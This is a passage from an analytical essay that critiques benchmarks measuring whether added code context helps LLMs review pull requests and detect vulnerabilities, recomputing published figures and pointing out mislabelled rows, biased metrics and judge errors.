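The BM25 rows in the main results table appear to be labelled with the wrong models. The table lists Claude's recall as 35.75, but Claude's recalculated total matches the 43.59 listed for GPT-5.2. The recalculated totals for the other four models also appear in the BM25 rows, to within 0.01, beside the wrong models. With no context and with embeddings, all ten recalculated totals match the right models. The comment counts also suggest that the BM25 rows are mislabelled. As printed, BM25 cut DeepSeek's output from 2.29 comments per patch to 0.89, but with the rows relabelled, the output falls only to 2.17.

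Here are the F1 scores with the BM25 rows as printed and as relabelled by this arithmetic:

| Model | No context | BM25, as printed | BM25, relabelled | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.46 | 9.98 | 14.64 | 13.48 | 16.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.71 | 15.59 | 9.98 | 8.94 | 6.67 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.03 | 14.69 | 15.59 | 15.63 | 6.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.19 | 14.64 | 11.69 | 11.74 | 4.59 |
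| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 14.00 | 11.69 | 14.69 | 14.36 | 6.82 |

With the relabelled rows, BM25 changes F1 by less than 0.7 points for every model, and Claude's 31 percent drop becomes a rise of 0.18 points.

Retrieval didn't help models find the repository-level issues either, though these were supposed to need it. With 233 such issues and five models, there were 1,165 chances to find one. The models found 366 with no context, 354 with BM25 and 353 with embeddings. This is a fair test of adding three similar snippets, but weak evidence about adding callers and callees, which text similarity often fails to find.

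A model reading a single hunk could find almost a third of the issues that need the repository, partly because the benchmark counts the pull request's title and description as repository-level context, and every prompt included them. A model can also guess correctly that a change will break something elsewhere. In addition, the five models tested were among the six that had supplied the 1,114 machine-written issues. Because 1,027 issues had each come from only one model, a model could score by repeating a comment it had made while the benchmark was being built.

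### Why the agent reported so little

Claude had a precision of 39.90 percent and a recall of 10.10 percent as an agent, compared with a precision of 8.70 percent and a recall of 42.86 percent with no context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents concentrate on the code they fetch and overlook obvious faults in the diff. A simpler explanation is that the agent was told to leave out suggestions, style preferences, general concerns about code quality and anything that only might be a problem, and to report an issue only if it was certain the issue was real.

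The prompt for the other conditions explicitly asked for maintainability and readability problems, which make up 626 of the 1,505 known issues. The agent was therefore instructed to ignore many of the issues that counted towards its recall. The published figures imply that Claude wrote roughly 2 comments per pull request as an agent and 37 with no context. A reviewer that writes so few comments will usually have higher precision and lower recall, regardless of what code it can read.

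Claude's recall on each group of issues shows what the agent gained and lost:

| What the issue needs | No context | BM25 | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 45.76 | 46.68 | 46.82 | 11.95 |
| File | 40.54 | 41.31 | 38.03 | 16.84 |
| Repository | 38.63 | 38.63 | 40.77 | 13.77 |

The agent did slightly better on repository-level issues than on those visible in the diff, whereas the other methods did worse on repository-level issues. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can use wider context. But the agent found far fewer repository-level issues than the same model did with no context. The ban on style comments could also have produced the pattern, because style problems are often visible in the diff alone.

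The agent's figures are also inconsistent. Weighting Claude's three recalls as before gives a total of 13.9 percent, not the reported 10.1 percent. The 13.9 percent also exceeds the 13.16 percent of issues for which the agent commented on the right lines, even though a match required commenting on the right lines. None of the five models' repository-level recalls corresponds to a whole number of issues out of 233, so these rows may come from a different run or a smaller set of issues.

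The claim that context helps in some programming languages and hurts in others relies on the same comparison. When the models ran as agents, Claude's F1 rose from 0.120 to 0.218 on Go and from 0.142 to 0.241 on Java, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.309 to 0.095 on C#. The comparison averages 20 pull requests per language and changes the instructions as well as the context, so a team can't use these figures to judge whether retrieval is likely to help in its own language.

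### Falling scores on SWE-PRBench

The case against adding context looks stronger in SWE-PRBench. Kumar tested eight models on 100 pull requests, using human reviewers' comments as the known issues, and gave each model three fixed versions of each prompt. The shortest contained the diff, a machine-written summary of the change and some details of the pull request. A longer version added code from the changed files and related files. The version labelled "full context" also included outlines of tests.

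| Model | Diff | With file code | With file code and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

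Every model scored lower with full context than with the diff alone. Kumar describes a steady decline across the three versions, but both Mistral models improved when the prompt also included the tests. Most of the loss occurred when the file code was added.

Kumar attributes the decline to attention dilution, meaning that the model can't reliably attend to the changed lines once unchanged code appears with them. The idea comes from research on long prompts, but these prompts average only about 2,000 tokens with the diff, 2,200 with file code and 2,500 with tests, lengths that all eight models handle routinely. Kumar accepts that length alone can't explain the result and blames the way the prompt presents the code. That may be right, but the experiment didn't vary the presentation, so it can't confirm this.

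The prompts suggest other causes. One is that they often included only part of the diff. The context builder allotted the diff 800 to 1,200 tokens and at most four files, but the median pull request in the full dataset changes six files and adds 158 lines. At ten tokens per line, 1,200 tokens hold about 120 lines. If a human reviewer commented on a file that the builder had left out, the model could match that comment only by luck.

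The diff may also have shrunk as the builder added other code, in which case the falling scores would partly reflect changes missing from the prompt. The file code had an allowance of 400 to 800 tokens, and related files could take another 100 to 300. Adding even 400 tokens of file code to a 2,000-token prompt should give 2,400 tokens, but the reported size is 2,200. Either the added sections were often nearly empty, or the builder cut something else to make room. Kumar doesn't give the size of the diff in each version, but has published the prompts, so anyone can count the diff's tokens.

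The builder also always took the added code from the commit before the pull request, so it could conflict with the diff. On the discount change, a model would read the new line, "return load_rate(user)", in the diff and then the old line, "return load_rate(user) / 100", in the file code. It might conclude that the division was still there. Even if it didn't, the old function would add little to what the deleted lines already showed. In the Go experiment, by contrast, adding the enclosing function raised the score. Conflicting versions are at least as plausible a cause of the decline as attention dilution, and they are easier to fix.

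The prompts had little room for the code that exposes a cross-file fault. Related files received at most 300 tokens, enough for one or two functions, and none if the benchmark had classified the issue as visible in the diff. The discount change could easily be classified that way, since a reviewer would probably attach the comment to the changed line. The prompt builder would then leave out checkout.py even in the full-context version.

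The benchmark sorts issues largely by whether the human comment is attached to a changed line, which is a poor guide to what a reviewer must read to find the fault. This weakens the main evidence for attention dilution, a sharp fall in scores on issues that supposedly need surrounding code. On those pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 with the diff to 0.10 with file code, and DeepSeek's from 0.20 to 0.10. But with the diff, Sonnet scored only 0.18 on issues visible in it, so it did better on the issues for which it supposedly lacked the evidence.

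Kumar reports each model's recall only for the version with the diff, so it is also unclear what got worse. The overall score is a weighted sum in which recall counts for 0.40 and precision for 0.25, with deductions for invented faults, repetition and too many comments that no human had made. Sonnet's drop of 0.068 could come from a 17-point fall in recall, a 27-point rise in the share of invented faults, or a mixture.

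All eight models received the same prompts, so their matching results are good evidence that these additions were harmful. They don't rule out a fault in the context builder, which would have affected every model. A test of 500 extra tokens is too narrow to support Kumar's recommendation to give reviewers only the diff, especially since OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed code better when it could explore the repository and run code.

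### One, three or five whole files

Most of the context in AACR-Bench and SWE-PRBench was short. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger additions on 601 review tasks from 70 Python projects. Seven models received the change, the text of the issue it was meant to resolve, and one or more whole files. BM25 keyword search selected the one, three or five files that best matched the issue text. In the oracle condition, the models instead received every file that the pull request changed, in the commit under review or in later commits before the merge.

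| Model | One file | Three files | Five files | Oracle files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.24 | 51.45 | 51.63 | 52.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.02 | 48.43 | 41.91 | 47.46 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.15 | 47.78 | 45.43 | 46.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.13 | 43.07 | 36.42 | 42.51 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.29 | 40.71 | 33.55 | 40.45 |
| GPT-5 | 44.75 | 49.87 | 40.17 | 41.96 |
| GPT-4o | 39.34 | 36.03 | 31.13 | 35.47 |

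All seven models scored lower with five files than with one, by an average of 7.2 points. The loss ranged from 0.61 points for Gemini to 13.74 for Qwen. GPT-5 did best with three files, so scores didn't always fall steadily as files were added. These results are the clearest sign in any of the three benchmarks that too much retrieved code can harm a review. Guo and colleagues didn't test the models without any files, so the results don't show whether one file is better than none.

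The scores likely declined because the fourth and fifth files were less relevant and made the useful code harder to pick out. Prompts that were too long to process don't explain the decline, because Guo and colleagues removed files that didn't fit within a model's input limit and gave a score of zero only if the prompt was still too long without any of them. Such a prompt would score zero in every condition.

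More surprisingly, six of the seven models did worse with the oracle files than with the single file that BM25 had found, and the seventh, Gemini, did only 0.13 points better. The oracle files are the ones that the pull request changed, and a reviewer may need others. If the discount pull request changed only discounts.py, the oracle would supply that file and omit checkout.py, rates.py and money.py, so the model would get more text around the change but none of the evidence against it.

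For larger pull requests, the oracle could even hint at what a reviewer asked for, because it includes files that the author changed only after the commit under review, perhaps in response to such a request. Most models did not benefit, which suggests that the drawback of so much text outweighed the hint.

Small differences between the scores Guo and colleagues report are hard to trust because the published overall scores don't match the formula they describe, which averages a model-based score and a rule-based one. For Gemini with the oracle files, the published components are 63.65 and 29.47, which average 46.56, but the published overall score is 52.37. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average is 46.99 and the published score is 47.46. By these averages, Claude would rank slightly ahead of Gemini, which the paper names as the best model. The two components may cover different subsets of the tasks,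 but the formula as described doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The rule-based part is also generous about location. It gives 70 percent of the location score for naming the right file, 15 percent for being close to the right line and 15 percent for being in the right hunk. Suppose the human reviewer commented on the changed line in discount, and the model commented on the line above, asking for a documentation string. The model's location score would be:

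0.70 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.985

The comment would lose marks for its wording, because another part of the score uses BLEU to measure overlap with the human text. A correct explanation in different words would also score low on BLEU, so a change in the overall score can reflect how a comment is phrased as well as which faults the model found.

### Benchmarks with whole pull requests and known bugs

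*SWR-Bench* (2025) supplies the full codebase for 1,000 manually verified pull requests, so it would suit a comparison between the diff alone and the diff with the callers of the changed code. ContextCRBench (2025) would be less suitable because, according to Zhang and colleagues, it limits the context to a single file, though it covers nine languages and 90 repositories.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) test whether a reviewer model can find known bugs, so they don't depend on what human reviewers happened to write. They take the bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues and their fixes. They then use git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed a line, to find the pull request that the faulty code came from. The model has to find the bug in that pull request. The verified part of the benchmark contains 174 such bugs.

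The best systems detected about a third of the bugs. GPT-5.2 found 33.0 percent and GPT-5-mini 33.7 percent, averaged over three model judges, when each model reviewed the diff and then reread it to look for missed bugs. Across four models, rereading raised the detection rate by 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points. As in the Go experiment, then, the models could have found some of the bugs they missed without seeing any more code. The instructions for rereading also told the models to keep doubtful findings, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

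These reviewers read only the diff, so the results can't show what context would add. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, was installed on copies of the repositories and may have read more than the diff, but it detected only 8.1 percent of the bugs. Google doesn't disclose which model the tool uses or how it gathers code, and the low rate could have many causes.

It is also uncertain how many of the 174 bugs can be found only with code from outside the diff. Pereira and colleagues write that they removed cases requiring external context. But for this step they gave a model the bug report and the fix, and asked only whether the fix corrects a bug that more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented. They did not ask whether the earlier diff contains enough evidence to find the bug. Some bugs that depend on other files probably remain, and a reviewer that reads only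 the diff has little chance of finding them.

Git blame can also point to a change that didn't cause the bug. Suppose `discount` correctly divided by 100 when it was written, and someone later changed `load_rate` to return a fraction. A programmer might then fix the resulting bug by removing the division. Git blame would trace the fixed line to the pull request that introduced the division, and the benchmark would count the reviewer as having missed a bug that didn't exist yet. This error is most likely when the fault lies in how two functions fit together, so it matters especially for tests of cross-unit context.

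### How a better review can get a lower score

Human reviewers don't record every fault in a pull request, but a benchmark that relies on their comments counts any other finding as an error or at best gives it no credit. Suppose reviewers mentioned four of the ten real issues in a pull request. If a model given the callers as well as the diff finds two more real issues than it did with the diff alone, and the reviewers missed both, those findings can't raise its score and may lower it.

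| | Diff | Diff and callers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 6 | 8 |
| Comments about real issues | 5 | 7 |
| Matches with the human list | 2 | 2 |
| Measured precision | 33% | 25% |
| Measured recall | 50% | 50% |
| Measured F1 | 40% | 33% |
| True precision | 83% | 88% |
| True recall | 50% | 70% |
| True F1 | 63% | 78% |

Adding the callers improves the review, but its measured F1 falls by 7 points. This measurement bias may be worst for cross-file faults, because human reviewers often read the diff on a web page and can miss the same code in other files that the model would miss.

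AACR-Bench gives some idea of how incomplete human review comments are. Engineers accepted 1,114 machine-written issues, nearly three times the 391 drawn from human threads. Models raised only 31 of those 391 human issues while the benchmark was being built. A model can therefore produce many valid comments and match almost none of the human ones.

Even AACR-Bench's longer list of issues is incomplete. Engineers accepted about half of the 2,145 model comments they checked when building the benchmark, but the same models' precision in its no-context test was only 5.6 to 11.3 percent. The two sets of comments came from different reviewing systems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many comments that the test counted as wrong were probably valid issues missing from the list.

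Annotators can also reject a correct comment. In one case that Zhang and colleagues present as an agent's mistake, a pull request to the project ragflow contained this line:

```python
if ty.lower().find("cha"):
```

The code seems meant to recognise text columns, whose type names contain "cha". Python's find returns −1 when it doesn't find the text, and an if statement treats −1 as true, so the condition also holds for an integer column. Claude explained this and warned that the code could assign the wrong default value. Zhang and colleagues classify the comment as incorrect and blame distraction by surrounding code, but Claude was right about how the line behaves. Whether the bug does any damage depends on the columns' defaults.

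### Errors by the model judge

Most of these benchmarks use another language model to decide whether two comments describe the same fault. If the judge sometimes accepts a false match, a reviewer that writes many comments gains the most. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of unrelated comments on the right lines. A reviewer with one such comment has a 5 percent chance of receiving credit for an issue it missed. With five comments, the chance is:

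1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent

A lenient judge could have raised the scores of reviewers without context on AACR-Bench. Without context, Claude commented on the right lines for 73.29 percent of the issues, but the judge accepted a match for only 42.86 percent. That left about 458 issues where a lenient judge could have given undeserved credit, but only about 46 when Claude worked as an agent. The comparison between the two setups therefore depends partly on how strict the judge was.

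Kumar checked the judge's work by reclassifying 30 comments without seeing its answers. They agreed on 25. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was:

(0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75

That agreement rate is respectable, but with only 30 comments the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 93 percent. A second judge reviewed 127 comments from ten pull requests and ranked the three prompt versions in the same order. The two judges agreed on 78.3 percent of comments written with the diff and 72.5 percent of those written with file code. Kumar suggests that comments based on file code are more specific and therefore harder to classify.

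Pereira and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judge the same comments. The three judges generally agreed on which method was better but gave different absolute scores. For all nine systems, GPT-5.4 rated the largest share of comments useful and DeepSeek the smallest. On a sample of 60 comments, Claude agreed with the majority of three human experts 71.7 percent of the time, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Some of the error attributed to model judges is therefore ordinary disagreement about what makes a comment useful.

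A context experiment normally uses one judge throughout, which removes the differences in strictness between judges. Using one judge doesn't help if context changes the kind of comment the model writes. A human reviewer might write beside the discount change, "This should stay a fraction." A model that has read the caller might write that checkout.py will now charge a negative amount. Both comments describe the same fault, but AACR-Bench's judge sees only the hunk and the two comments, and could easily treat them as separate concerns. If the model attached its comment to the subtraction in checkout.py, the comment would fail the requirement for overlapping lines, however clearly it explained the bug.

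## Evidence from vulnerability detection with callers and callees

Much of the uncertainty in review benchmarks comes from deciding whether two differently worded comments describe the same fault. In vulnerability detection, a model labels code as containing a security flaw or not, so a program can check the answer without a model judge.

Public databases give each known vulnerability a CVE number, and many entries link to the commit that fixed it. Researchers can label the affected function "vulnerable" before the fix and "safe" after it. They can then add callers or callees to the prompt, keep everything else the same, and count how many of the model's answers change.

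The main difference from code review is that the model judges a function, not a change. If it saw only the new version of `discount`, it would have to assess `return load_rate(user)` without knowing that the old version divided by 100. The label "safe" means only that the known flaw is gone, so a model that finds a different, real flaw in the fixed version is marked wrong.

### Where the labels come from

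*ReposVul* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,134 CVE entries from 1,491 projects in C, C++, Java and Python, and includes the callers and callees of the affected code. Because security fixes often include unrelated edits, Wang and colleagues used a language model and several static analysers to judge whether each changed file belonged to the fix, and kept the files on which the tools agreed. In files that belonged to the fix, they labelled every changed function as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. A manual check of 50 cases per language found these labels 80 to 90 percent accurate, depending on the language.

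Even an accurate label can assign a fault to one function when the fault comes from how two functions interact. In CVE-2017-6308, checked_xmalloc passes xmalloc a memory size that can overflow. Wang and colleagues note that neither function is faulty by itself. Developers could have added the missing check to either function, and the one they edited would get the "vulnerable" label.

### The comparison in C, C++ and Python

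*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of callers and callees. It illustrates the problem using an example from libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories. When one of the library's functions receives an empty packet, it sets a pointer to null and reports success, which could be a sensible convention. But a caller in another file uses the pointer without checking it, and the program crashes.

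The study drew 509 vulnerabilities from ReposVul and gave four low-cost models the function alone, the function with its direct callees, or the function with its direct callers. The table shows the percentage of functions that each model classified as vulnerable.

| Language and model | Function alone | With callees | With callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| C, Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
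| C, GPT-5 Mini | 90.5 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
| C, GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6 | 51.0 | 68.8 |
| Python, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Python, Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| Python, GPT-5 Mini | 89.6 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| Python, GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.7 | 74.1 | 70.4 |

The Python results with callers or callees cover at most 27 functions per model, so one function changes a result by about four percentage points. The C++ results cover at most 18 functions tested alone, 6 with callees and 5 with callers, so Lira and colleagues were right to leave C++ out of their statistical tests.

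The columns also cover different functions, because the call graph supplied no callers or callees for many of them. Lira and colleagues ran a second comparison, across all three languages, on functions available both with and without the added code. Adding callees lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's figure from 73.8 to 54.0 percent on 237 functions, and adding callers lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 87.8 to 77.0 percent on 213. Both drops were statistically significant. But adding callers lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's figure only from 70.6 to 69.2 percent, a difference of three functions, so most of its drop with callers in the table probably comes from the change of sample. Neither Haiku's nor Gemini's figure changed significantly.

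The added code roughly doubled the average C prompt, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers. This added little to the cost. At Haiku's price of $1 per million input tokens, callees added about a quarter of a cent per function. Running all the available C functions with one kind of input cost $0.19 to $0.22 with GPT-4.1 Mini, $0.50 to $0.58 with Gemini and $1.19 to $1.38 with Haiku. GPT-5 Mini cost $0.68 for the functions alone. The whole experiment, including Python and C++, cost between $0.87 and $7.23 per model.

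### An F1 of 0.978 with no harmless code

Lira and colleagues report that Gemini's F1 on C was at least 0.978 with every input. But their test set contained only vulnerable functions, as they acknowledge. A model couldn't raise a false alarm, so its precision was always 1, and F1 depended only on recall (R):

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

Gemini's recall of 0.958 with callees gives 0.978. A program that printed "vulnerable" every time, without reading any code, would score a perfect 1.

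Suppose instead that a program flags 96 percent of functions at random. Its F1 depends almost entirely on how many harmless functions the test contains:

| Test set | Harmless functions flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable functions | 0 | 100% | 0.98 |
| The same, plus their 100 fixed versions | 96 | 50% | 0.66 |
| The same 100, plus 9,900 harmless functions | 9,504 | 1% | 0.02 |

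The drops with added context are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 Mini called fewer functions vulnerable when it was given their callees. The extra code may have made vulnerabilities harder for it to detect, or made the model less likely to flag any function. If, for example, its false-alarm rate on fixed functions had also fallen from 70 to 20 percent, the callees would have made it a much better detector. Lira and colleagues conclude that the function alone is the best input, but their data can't support that. They could have tested the fixed versions too, since ReposVul contains them.

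One rater checked whether the models understood the flaws and gave 928 of 986 explanations full marks for correctness. This suggests that the models weren't simply guessing, but the scores look generous. GPT-4.1 Mini received full marks on 91 percent of its explanations, although it had called only 76 percent of the functions vulnerable. Either the sample favoured flaws that the model had caught, or the rater gave credit for explanations that came with the wrong verdict. The rater saw only explanations written from the function alone, so the check can't show whether callers or callees improved them.

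### Scoring vulnerable and fixed versions as a pair

An earlier benchmark, JitVul, included the fixed versions. In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested models on functions from 879 vulnerabilities, before and after each fix, with the repository as it stood at the time. Their main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right.

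A model that calls every function vulnerable gets an F1 of 66.7 percent on a balanced test, but its pairwise accuracy is zero because it gets every fixed version wrong. In the simplest setup, with only the function and a basic prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 65.96 percent and a pairwise accuracy of 1.02 percent.

Yildiz and colleagues compared that setup with two ways of adding context. One supplemented the prompt with the five callers and callees whose text most resembled the function. The other used an agent that could list callers and callees and read any function's definition. They tried each with four prompts. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent.

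| Model and prompt | Function alone | Five callers and callees | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, basic | 3.36 | 2.05 | 12.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 3.36 | 4.86 | 16.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 7.56 | 7.27 | 20.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini, both | 11.76 | 4.68 | 14.29 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 1.02 | 1.03 | 17.63 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.02 | 18.66 | 19.13 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 4.44 | 2.39 | 18.91 |
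| GPT-4o, both | 17.63 | 18.79 | 18.89 |

Supplying a fixed set of callers and callees improved results in four cases and worsened them in four. The agent did best in every row. Yildiz and colleagues conclude that fetching code as needed helps a model recognise what makes a function vulnerable.

That conclusion is too strong, because pairwise accuracy penalizes one-sided guessing but rewards balanced guessing. Flipping a fair coin gets both versions right 25 percent of the time, which is better than every result in the table. Answering "vulnerable" at random 70 percent of the time would give a pairwise accuracy of 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent and an F1 of 58.3 percent. The GPT-4o agent with the basic prompt scored 17.63 percent and 57.77 percent on these measures. The agent's advantage over the plain model could therefore come entirely from answering "vulnerable" less often.

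A better measure also counts the reversed pairs, in which the model calls the vulnerable version safe and the fixed version vulnerable. Guessing produces as many reversed pairs as correct ones, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect:

correct pairs − reversed pairs = recall − false-alarm rate

Yildiz and colleagues don't give the number of reversed pairs for each method, but they write that it usually rose with pairwise accuracy. They also report a precision of about 50 percent for all the methods, which on a balanced test means that each method flagged fixed functions about as often as vulnerable ones.

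GPT-4o is an old model, and the test may also have favoured showing it the function alone. JitVul takes its cases from PrimeVul, which leaves out fixes that changed several functions, as Li and colleagues point out in their study of selected context profiles. Yildiz and colleagues don't know how many of their 879 flaws depend on other functions.

### Right verdict, wrong explanation

A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, describe a function with an unsafe call to strncpy, which copies text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a different call and praised the strncpy call as good practice. A developer who followed its advice would have left the flaw in place.

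To measure how common this is, they tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. The prompts contained far more than the function:

- its callees, and its callers up to three calls away
- the definitions of the types it used, traced through any aliases
- the global variables that the related functions read or changed
- the libraries it imported

The researchers determined the cause of each flaw from the fix, the code and the developers' discussions. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each model's output identified the same cause.

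Of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3 percent) came with a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6 percent with a basic prompt and 26.1 percent when the prompt named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 judged the explanations, and a manual check found that 9 percent of those it rejected were correct and 1.5 percent of those it accepted were wrong. Correcting for both errors would lower the overall share only to about 29 percent.

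The models' verdicts were also poor, with 52.5 percent of 4,560 correct on a test where guessing would get 50 percent. Even with all this context, every model explained both versions correctly in fewer than 30 percent of pairs. Lu and colleagues didn't run the same test without the context, so it may have helped, made no difference or done harm. In an exploratory test, Claude Code and Codex fetched their own context and reached F1 scores of 78.48 and 81.40 percent when a detection counted only if the explanation was right. Lu and colleagues don't name the models behind these agents or test those models without tools, so these scores don't isolate the effect of context either.

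Wrong explanations matter even more in code review, because the author acts on the comment. Suppose a reviewer model flagged the discount change because user might be null. A yes-or-no test would count that as a success, but the author would add a null check and the shop would still calculate a total of −1400. Counting only verdicts doesn't show whether the model used checkout.py or just became more likely to flag any change.

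### Newer models with access to the repository

*DREA* both reports pairwise results and checks the explanations, using newer models and 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions. In its system, a stronger model directs the investigation, and a small model searches the repository and returns short findings. In the comparison, the stronger model received only the function.

| Model and input | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Vulnerable functions flagged | Flagged for the right reason |
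|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function alone | 19 | 12 | 39 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA | 42 | 7 | 80 | 36 |
| GLM-4.7, function alone | 26 | 15 | 54 | 29 |
| GLM-4.7, DREA | 34 | 13 | 59 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2, function alone | 21 | 4 | 42 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2, DREA | 30 | 5 | 53 | 36 |

Correct pairs rose for all three models and reversed pairs hardly increased, so the gain doesn't seem to come from guessing. These results are better evidence than JitVul's that access to the repository helps, although the smaller gains could be due to chance.

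With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 41 more vulnerable functions, but judging by its explanations, the number it flagged for the right reason rose by only 13. Counting verdicts alone would make the benefit of context look about three times as large.

How DeepSeek received the code also mattered. When it searched the repository itself and read the raw code, it got only 24 pairs right and flagged 64 percent of the fixed functions. When it received the whole file and no tools, it got 26 pairs right. The small model's short findings may have helped by reducing the amount of irrelevant code DeepSeek had to read. RepoAudit similarly did better when its model read one function at a time. But the findings also included the small model's own observations about security, so DeepSeek received another model's judgment as well as a summary of the code.

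Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, looked for unknown vulnerabilities in a working TypeScript project. The flaws were not public, so the models couldn't have memorised reports of them. They used CodeQL to build a block of context with callers, callees, paths from outside input and hints about dangerous operations. They then reviewed the agents' reports. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs, followed by the share of reports that were not confirmed.

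| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt, project documents | Detailed prompt, CodeQL context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 84.0 (6.6%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 69.0 (16.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 31.5 (14.8%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 17.5 (17.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

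Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that the three cheaper models found more vulnerabilities with CodeQL context than with the minimal prompt, while GPT-5.5 found the same number. But those two setups differ in their instructions as well as their context. Adding CodeQL context to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma.

Even that comparison may be unfair, because the agent probably did much more work with the detailed prompt alone. GLM's runs cost $70.80 each with that prompt and $24.10 with the CodeQL context added, and adding text to a prompt should not cut the cost by two thirds. The project documents are a better control, since they also add text to the detailed prompt. The cheaper models found 8 to 18 more vulnerabilities with the CodeQL context than with the documents, and GPT-5.5 found 4 fewer. This suggests that structural context helps weaker models more, but a model's total could shift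 by a third from one run to the next.

In a small check on 21 known flaws in C and C++ code, each model found one or two more flaws with the CodeQL context than without it. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 14 to 15. The direction is encouraging, but the check didn't count false alarms.

### Callers against callees

Of these studies, only that of Lira and colleagues compares callers with callees on the same functions. GPT-4.1 Mini called 68.2 percent of 129 functions vulnerable when given callers and 46.5 percent when given callees, a significant difference. GPT-5 Mini called 77.9 percent vulnerable with callers and 83.6 percent with callees, a difference of only seven functions. Haiku and Gemini gave nearly the same results with either. The test included no functions whose vulnerabilities had been fixed, so even the large difference for GPT-4.1 Mini shows only that callers made it more likely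 to answer "vulnerable". The studies with newer models supply callers and callees together or let an agent choose, so they can't show which helps more.

Individual cases better show what callers and callees can each reveal. In libgit2, the function returned a null pointer, and only a caller showed that this was dangerous. *VULPO* (2025) describes the opposite case in the Linux kernel, where a function used the result of devm_kasprintf without checking it for null. A small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently classified the code as safe until its prompt included devm_kasprintf and the function it calls, which can return null when memory runs out. A larger model may correctly predict how a common kernel function behaves without seeing its code, but it couldn't predict what a private function like load_rate returns.

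Detecting some flaws requires code that is neither a caller nor a callee of the flawed function. In one of *DREA*'s cases, a function for publishing drafts looked properly protected because it checked whether the user could publish in general, but it didn't check whether the user could publish that particular draft. Part of the evidence for the flaw was in the neighbouring functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts, which all passed the draft to the permission check.

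## Dependencies that retrieval misses, by accident or by design

So far the code that exposes the discount bug has been easy to find, because checkout.py calls discount by name. Many programs connect a function to its caller less directly. Suppose the shop keeps its pricing functions in a table called RULES, so that staff can switch between them in a settings file:

```python
# discounts.py
@rule("member")    # stores the function below as RULES["member"]
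def discount(user) -> Rate:
    return load_rate(user)

# checkout.py
rate = RULES[settings.price_rule](user)
total = price * (1 - rate)
charge(total)
```

If the settings file sets price_rule to "member", checkout.py calls discount and the total is −1400, as before. But checkout.py no longer contains the word "discount". A typical code graph has no edge between checkout.py and discount, and a text search for the function's name doesn't find the caller. The context builder therefore reports that discount has no callers, and the reviewer model may approve the change as safe.

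A false report of "no callers" can do more harm than no report, because without one the reviewer model might have searched for callers itself. An agentic reviewer that noticed the line above the function could still search for RULES and find the calculation.

### Why real calls are missing from the graph

The shop has a good reason for its table, since staff can change the pricing without editing the checkout. Most missing edges come from ordinary techniques like this one:

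| Technique | In the shop | Why the edge is missing |
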